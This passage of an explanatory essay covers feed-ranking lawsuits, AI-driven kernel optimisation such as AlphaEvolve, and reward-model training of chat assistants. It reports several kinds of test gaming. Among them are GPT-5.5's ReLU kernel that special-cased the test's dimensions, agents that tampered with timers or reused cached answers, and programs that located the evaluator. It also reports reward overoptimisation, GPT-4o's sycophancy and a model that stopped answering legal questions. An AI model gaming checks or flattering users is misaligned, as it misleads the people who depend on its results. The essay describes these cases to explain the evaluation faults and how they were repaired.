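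Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for everyone, on phones as well as computers, would have larger effects, because writers would then have a reason to produce different posts. Facebook's experience in 2018 makes this plausible, but these experiments could not test it.

### Platforms and courts in 2026

The large platforms still rank feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Legal pressure on them has mostly concerned the time that children and teenagers spend on the apps, rather than the ranking itself.

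In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). In August, Meta went to trial against state attorneys general who accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and of misleading the public about the risks (Revell, *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children*, 2026). Meta settled on 26 August, for $17.1 billion according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026).

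Meta's summary of the settlement, in Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*, lists strict time limits for teenagers, no access at night and no notifications during school hours. These rules limit teenagers' use of the feed, but the summary mentions no change to what the ranking maximises.

A second Los Angeles trial began in October over features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and at the end of the month the case was due to continue against only Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Snap denies the claims and says its app "opens to a camera, not a feed".

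## Automated code optimisation: faster programs and faulty speed tests

Facebook needed months to find out how its new ranking had changed what people posted, but a new version of a computer program can often be judged within seconds, because another program can run it, check its answers and time it. AI systems can therefore try thousands of versions and keep the fastest. Google has used this method to save computing power in its data centres. But in tests with weaker checks, AI models have also written programs that only seemed fast because they skipped the work, including one that appeared to be 374 times faster but returned its input unchanged.

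### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves programs by trial and selection (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version. AlphaEvolve picks a good earlier version from a database, and a few others as examples, and puts their code and scores into a prompt for Gemini, Google's large language model (a model that writes text and code). Gemini proposes an edit. The evaluator runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores the program with its score so that later rounds can build on the best versions.

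The database also keeps some variety, which stops the search from getting stuck on one idea. To save time, the evaluator can run quick tests first and run the slow ones only on versions that pass. Gemini can propose many bad edits without much harm, because they score badly and the search drops them. But if a fault in the evaluator gives a bad edit a high score, the search will keep it just as it would a good one.

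The DeepMind team used AlphaEvolve to search for ways to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. To rule out methods that were only approximately right, the team had the evaluator round each number in a proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it. AlphaEvolve found an exact method for complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known of its kind since 1969.

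Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

### What Google gained

Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can leave a machine with free processors but no free memory, or the reverse. No job can use what is left over, so engineers call it stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short scoring rule that reduces this waste. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

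−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when *c* equals *m*, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory (the numbers are invented). On a machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free, *m* is only 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 72 GB of memory free with only 2 processors to use it.

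Novikov's team developed the rule in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on more recent, held-out workloads. After Google introduced the rule in all its data centres, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

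The second gain came from a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a chip that does many calculations at once. This kernel splits a large multiplication into tiles, and AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the best tile size for the shape of the matrices. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's real users, used half in the search and kept the rest for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. The search took days instead of the months engineers had needed for such work.

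A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had taken two days to find better cache policies, the rules for which data to keep in a chip's fastest memory. Earlier efforts had taken people months. The system also reduced by 20% the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage for each request.

Wrong answers could not have produced the scores of the scheduling rule or the tiling rule, because the first only ranks machines that Borg has already determined can run the job, and the second changes how the kernel divides a multiplication without changing the result. In another project, AlphaEvolve edited a kernel's code directly and made the kernel 32% faster. Those edits could have introduced wrong answers, so the team compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct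 for all possible inputs.

### The ReLU shortcut

Most tests of AI-written kernels give the model more freedom and have no experts at the end. The best-known is KernelBench, a set of 250 problems that researchers at Stanford University released in 2025. Each problem is a short program in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, and the model has to write a faster kernel that does the same thing. The evaluator runs both on random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. It then divides PyTorch's time by the kernel's, so a speedup of 2 means the kernel takes half as long.

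One KernelBench problem is to compute ReLU, a function that returns *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, describes the kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for this problem. The kernel checks whether the input has the exact dimensions of the test data, 4,096 by 393,216. If so, it returns the input unchanged. Otherwise it runs a genuine ReLU. The kernel passed the standard test with a reported speedup of 374 times. When the researchers multiplied the test inputs by −1, the correct output became all zeros, and the kernel failed because it still returned its input.

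The prompt included the code that generated the test data, so GPT-5.5 could work out what the data looked like. Hiding the dimensions would be a poor remedy, since programmers need them to write fast kernels. The study also counted the fastest correct answer out of five, so one answer that took the shortcut was enough to win.

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the result was false, without anyone reading the code. A genuine ReLU on this input has to read 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write as many, about 12.9 GB in total. The chip in the study moves at most 4.8 TB per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a real speedup of 374, PyTorch would have needed a full second. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, gives about 7 milliseconds for its ReLU problem on an older chip.

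### Why the average fell from 1.43 to 0.88

Under the standard test, GPT-5.5's kernels had an average speedup over PyTorch of 1.43. When Zhang and colleagues made two changes to the test, the average fell to 0.88, so the kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. This was still the best result of the seven models they tested. The average is a geometric mean, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out.

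One change was a fairer baseline. Recent Nvidia chips can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and a PyTorch user can turn this on with one line of code. The standard test timed PyTorch with this setting off, so a kernel could look fast just by using the lower precision. The other change was a set of hidden tests that also required correct answers when the inputs were three times larger, a hundred times smaller or negative.

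The importance of each change depends on the type of problem. On chains of several operations, which usually include a large matrix multiplication, the fair baseline cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fair baseline then lowered it to 0.90. The following table counts the problems on which each change mattered for at least one of the seven models. The baseline mattered if a model lost at least half of its speedup, and the hidden tests mattered if a kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one.

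| | Fair baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| Chains of operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Complete AI models (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

Most of the fall therefore came from the slow baseline, a measurement error that would have exaggerated the speedups of legitimate kernels too. At least one kernel failed a hidden test because of an ordinary programming error rather than an exploit. It used a well-known shortcut for calculating variance that works for small inputs but becomes inaccurate for larger ones, a mistake that human programmers also make.

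AI models can write fast kernels despite the 0.88 figure. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. On one of them, PyTorch ran seven operations in turn and went back to the chip's main memory each time. GPT-5.5's kernel did all seven in one pass, ran 8.5 times faster and passed every hidden test. When the researchers repeated the study in a lower-precision number format, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware automatically, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations. The models also had to write each kernel without seeing how it performed, whereas AlphaEvolve learns from thousands of scored attempts.

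Some faulty kernels got past the repaired test. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models read the code of 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four of those to be cheats. One of the four, which was 8.3 times faster than PyTorch, averages a calculation over about a billion random numbers but pairs them with the wrong labels. Because the data are random, the average comes out almost the same as it would with the right labels.

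Another of the four kernels is harder to classify. It multiplies the numbers in a long row one after another and stops when the running product reaches zero. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the computer to store after about 150 of the 32,768 numbers, so the kernel skips nearly all the work and is 4.3 times faster. Its answers are still right, because a zero product stays zero whatever ordinary numbers follow, but its speed depends on the test data.

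### Tests that accept all zeros

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that a program that returns only zeros would pass the correctness check on 4 of the 60 KernelBench problems they examined. At the precision they used, the check accepts any output within about 0.01 of the right one. One of the four problems asks for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average share is about 0.0000025, so zero is well within the tolerance.

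Two kernels in their own results benefited from this fault. One had a reported speedup of 283 but had written only 0.3% of its output. The researchers investigated it because such a speed was physically impossible. The other had a less conspicuous speedup of 1.74, and for two days the researchers believed it was their best result. It had calculated the shares in blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1.

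Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring errors relative to the size of the right answer, checking how much of the output a kernel has written, and testing known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. With the four faulty problems removed and these checks in place, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of the remaining 56 problems. Its kernels ran faster than the fastest of three versions of PyTorch on 22 of those problems, by a median factor of 1.235. This median covers only those 22 problems, so it does not contradict the average of 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

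Zhang and colleagues found three other problems where the correct output is all zeros. One replaces every positive number with zero, then every negative number. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three cases and returned zeros directly, with speedups of 71x, 34x and 235x. No hidden test can catch this because the output is correct. The problems themselves were faulty, so the researchers removed them.

### The Sakana episode and the repairs since

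In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", named after CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Like AlphaEvolve, it combined a language model with evolutionary search. The company said the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Outsiders could not reproduce these speedups, and a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had cheated, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

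Sakana AI acknowledged the fault within days. In a statement quoted in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. It concluded that its method "is powerful but can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox". That September its researchers published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), with a new benchmark, robust-kbench, designed to close such loopholes.

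KernelBench's makers describe a common trick that also exploits memory. The evaluator runs the PyTorch program first, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. A kernel that does nothing may then receive the same memory for its output, so the evaluator finds the correct answer there.

Cheating also appeared when researchers used KernelBench to train a model. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was rewarded with 0.3 points for each correct kernel, plus the kernel's speedup. On new problems, the model's average best speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. In early experiments, however, smaller models had often just copied the PyTorch program, and stronger ones had rewritten the easy operations and left the hard one to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations. They think weak models cheat because they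 can't earn a reward any other way. But more capable models can cheat too, as GPT-5.5 did on the ReLU problem.

KernelBench enlarged many of its problems that had run too briefly to time well, and offered more varied test inputs. It also warned that new exploits appear whenever known ones are patched, and are often harder to detect.

Nvidia replaced the PyTorch baseline with a limit that software cannot move. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate the shortest time in which a chip could possibly do each of 235 tasks, given how fast it can calculate and move data. If *L* is this limit, *B* the time of an already optimised program and *K* the time of the new kernel, the score is

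(*B* − *L*) / [(*K* − *L*) + (*B* − *L*)]

With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Any kernel faster than the limit triggers an inspection for cheating. This check would expose the ReLU shortcut, but not a smaller cheat like the softmax kernel with its 1.74x speedup, if that kernel was still slower than the limit.

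When Nvidia's own AI agents attempted the tasks, the evaluator rejected 589 of their submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reason, in 259 cases, was that the code calculated at a lower precision than the task required. In 134 cases the code replaced the timing functions so that they reported shorter times, much as some agents tamper with tests in general software work. Another 100 hid work outside the period the timer measured, and 67 saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it again during the timed runs. The evaluator now gives each run fresh inputs at new memory addresses, checks that the timer is unaltered, and rejects all-zero outputs unless zeros are plausible. An AI model also reviews every submission, and people review any that might become a new baseline.

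Researchers have kept finding faults since the summer of 2026. In August, *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compared KernelBench's original check with a much stricter one. The original accepted 93.7% of a large set of kernels, including 1,487 that the stricter check rejected. Only 14 kernels passed the stricter check but failed the original. One rejected kernel got its fourfold speedup by reusing the same memory for every answer, so each new answer would overwrite the last.

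In October, *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) described a program that scored a speedup of 5,309 by reusing its previous answer. Its speedup on fresh inputs was 20, so it was also a real improvement. The benchmark now draws its final inputs from a secret source that the model cannot query. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), from the same month, found cheating in programs meant to plan data transfers between cloud servers. These programs located the evaluator in the running software and used it to pick the best of several plans. The researchers discarded every result above a score that no genuine program had reached. This filter is practical, but it would also discard a real breakthrough.

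Some gains have held up under better tests. In November, *ForgeKernel* (2026) reported kernels that were on average 5.54 times faster than SOL-ExecBench's optimised baseline on 26 tasks. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) rechecks each new best kernel on sizes and extreme values outside the benchmark. Of the kernels checked by 11 November, 95.9% held up and 1.8% failed. But a weaker set-up can still produce almost no speedup. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) set a target of a 1.2-fold median speedup in advance, then gave a cheaper model one attempt at each of KernelBench's 100 single operations. The median speedup for its correct kernels was 1.0001-fold.

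### Why gains in production are harder to fake

A benchmark times a kernel and then discards its output. In a working system, other programs use the output, so a kernel that returns an old answer or skips part of the calculation soon causes visible errors. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) imitates this by running each kernel inside the complete software of an AI model and checking the accuracy of the model's answers. The timer runs in a separate process that the kernel cannot access. Working systems also receive inputs that nobody chose for a test. Google measured its scheduling rule by the resources recovered across its data centres, and the rule only scores machines, so it cannot falsify that measurement.

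The overall gain from a faster kernel depends on how much of the running time that kernel takes up. If an operation takes 3% of the running time, making it 1.235 times faster saves only about 0.6% of the total. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven real workloads and found that kernels of the kind AI models can currently improve took up between 8.9% and 58.2% of the time. The share was lowest for a large language model, which spends most of its time on matrix multiplications that experts have already optimised. For that model, they estimate a realistic overall gain of 1.3%, close to the 1% that Google obtained in production from its much faster kernel.

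Even in production, a team learns only about what it measures. Faster code often uses more memory, which the original KernelBench did not measure. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. A kernel that is twice as fast but needs three times the memory can crash a server, which engineers would notice. A smaller increase might only leave less memory for other jobs, and engineers who measured only running time would miss it.

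A gain can also disappear when conditions change. On one KernelBench problem, GPT-5.5 combined the same four steps into one for two number formats. The kernel was 1.7 times faster than PyTorch in one format and almost five times slower in the other. A company that changes its chips or number formats therefore has to measure again, and its engineers may have to adapt code that no person wrote. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule over one learned by a neural network partly because people can read and debug it, an advantage not included in the 0.7%.

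## Chat assistants trained on human ratings

Programs can check a kernel's output and speed, but they cannot reliably check whether a condolence letter is tactful, so developers of chat assistants start from human judgement. They pay people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This method made language models useful as assistants, but it also led some of them to flatter users, because ratings reflect what people like, which may be neither true nor good for them.

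### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on pages from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model with no other training might respond to a question by listing more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

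A team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and retrained its language model GPT-3 in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, the retrained GPT-3 wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

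A reward model gives each answer a number *r*. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

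The assistant's coded objective is then to maximise

average reward − *λ* × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assistant has moved from the model it started as. Developers calculate it by dividing the probability that the assistant gives each of its answers by the probability that the starting model gave that answer, then averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. If the assistant always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in 100, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. The developers choose *λ*, which sets how heavily they penalise the divergence.

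In 2022 the contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the team trained a model of GPT-3's size the same way, the contractors preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the new models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including translation from French, but the team recovered most of this loss by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training.

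Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred the new models about as often as those who had, which shows that the models had not just learned particular raters' preferences. This check could not detect a bias that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers.

### Pushing a reward model too far

A reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, so an assistant can score well with it and still give answers that they would dislike. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when this starts to happen. Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and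 tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation.

The researchers optimised against the proxy with two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and for best-of-*n* the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, is

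*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constant *α* reflects the early gain and *β* the damage that builds up later. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, the slope of the curve is *α* − 2*βd*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where it equals *α*²/4*β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25 (values chosen for illustration), the peak is at *d* = 2 and the score there is 1:

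| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.00 |

In this example, choosing from ten answers gives most of the benefit. Choosing from 60,000 is worse than choosing from ten, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer.

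The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a fit made afterwards.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of swirling air. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts, and the gold model's scores were evidently imperfect.

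Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the raters compared. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in those comparisons, the reward model learns to favour length. The assistant then writes answers longer than any the raters saw, and the extra words no longer help. A later section covers the theorems on when this happens.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The popular KL penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Making the assistant larger (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) barely changed where the gold score peaked. The researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate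 the reward model.

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons during training. If an assistant covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of *βd* ln *k*. This assumes the constants stay the same from stage to stage, which the team did not test.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits such training when another model, GPT-4, judges quality.

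More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that an assistant could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Over that range the data increases 500-fold, but √(ln *M*) rises by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln *M* fitted almost as well, but for the two larger ones the square root was clearly better. According to their theory, developers should stop optimising when the KL divergence reaches a limit proportional to ln *M*, so doubling the comparisons allows only a little more optimisation.

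In all these experiments, the gold score was the goal by definition. Human ratings add a further gap between the score and the goal, because raters may prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues group it with wordiness and excessive politeness as surface features that tend to go with high ratings and are easier to produce than a better answer.

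The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. As with the weights in Facebook's feed, changing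 how much each reward counts can change which answer scores highest.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

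The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in both training and the trial. The hospital risk score had the same problem, since a model trained on costs would have passed a check against costs.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up has the same weakness as a click in a social media feed, because it records the user's immediate reaction, not whether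 the advice turned out well.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block launches over faults in a model's behaviour or personality, even when its metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to the people who test models by hand. This is sensible, because those testers gave the only warning the company reports having had before the launch. But their judgement is hard to standardise, and a company under pressure to release a popular model may be tempted to overrule it again.

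### The goblins

A second OpenAI episode was mostly harmless, but the company traced its cause more precisely. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked it for verbal tics. They found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and at first nobody was very worried. They became much more frequent with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

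OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all answers but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, they therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did.

OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for suitably nerdy answers. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word, which nobody had intended. OpenAI does not say that the reward came from human ratings, so the episode is evidence about rewards for style in general.

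The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so a highly rewarded answer that mentioned a goblin could become an example for the next model to imitate. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

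OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

Mentions of goblins are easy to notice because the word is rare and a computer can count it. If a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, for example, such advice could spread in the same way, and a simple word count would not reveal it.

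### Why grading on accuracy rewards guessing

Language models also produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements given with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Part of the cause lies in the first stage of training. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that, even if the training text contains no errors, the model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear in the text exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong.

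Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right gets *p* points on average, while "I don't know" gets zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday, where a blind guess is right about once in 365 tries.

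Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions (the numbers are invented). One admits ignorance on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 8 of them right:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score for accuracy alone | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | 36 |

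A developer who picks the model with the higher accuracy will pick the one that is wrong 32 times.

If each wrong answer costs *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% for a 1-point penalty and 75% for a 3-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the main tests to penalise wrong answers in this way, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would achieve little as long as the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

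No single penalty suits everyone, because a wrong answer matters more to a doctor than to someone doing a crossword. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should usually train a model to report honest probabilities, using a proper scoring rule like those weather forecasters use, and let each user decide how high the probability must be before acting on an answer. The best threshold is the harm from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from wrongly holding back. The main objection, which Gans accepts, is that people may find probabilities hard to use, in which case building the threshold into the model can serve them better.

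### A legal model that stopped answering

A badly chosen reward can also have the opposite effect. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write like a lawyer. Their reward came from a formula instead of human raters. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, and gave nothing for a correct answer. They then tested the model on 320 legal questions, each of which required it to finish with a line saying yes or no:

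| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a yes-or-no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model lost marks because it almost always failed to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose, but there were only about 35 of them, too few to tell whether it had become better or worse at law.

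Sahoo and Shenk prove that a policy of never answering is optimal under a reward of this kind, provided that leaving out the answer does not make the text any less lawyerly. But their experiment does not establish that the model learned to avoid commitment. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. By the end of training most answers reached the limit, so the final line may have been cut off. Testing the same model with a higher limit would settle the question.

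Asking for the answer at the start and capping the reward for length would be easy fixes. The researchers also suggest rewarding correct answers. They estimate that a bare "yes" scored about 2 points less for style than a typical long answer, so the reward for being correct would have to be larger than that to make up the difference.

Checking the citations would require a database of real cases. Every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers had a plausible form, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. They also designed a score to detect text that merely looks expert, but it depended mostly on length, so it rose almost to its maximum as the reward increased.

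### Sycophancy in 2026 models

In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy and hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault to sycophancy. The comparison is between two complete models, so it does not show which training change caused the improvement.

Some older tests can no longer measure progress. One of them, SycophancyEval, checks whether a model echoes the user's opinions, withdraws a correct answer when the user objects, or accepts a false premise. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models now do so little of this that the test cannot distinguish between them.

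The same study found much more social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image. It used accounts of personal conflicts in which other people had judged the writer to be in the wrong. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing in five of ten cases. With the study's own method, which changes how the model reasons through a case without retraining it, it did so in none, though ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Another test gave models each side of the same dispute in turn. Even with the new method, three models told both sides that they were not at fault in 60 to 80% of cases.

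Other researchers have tried to suppress sycophancy by altering a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, published in *Nature* the same year, that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

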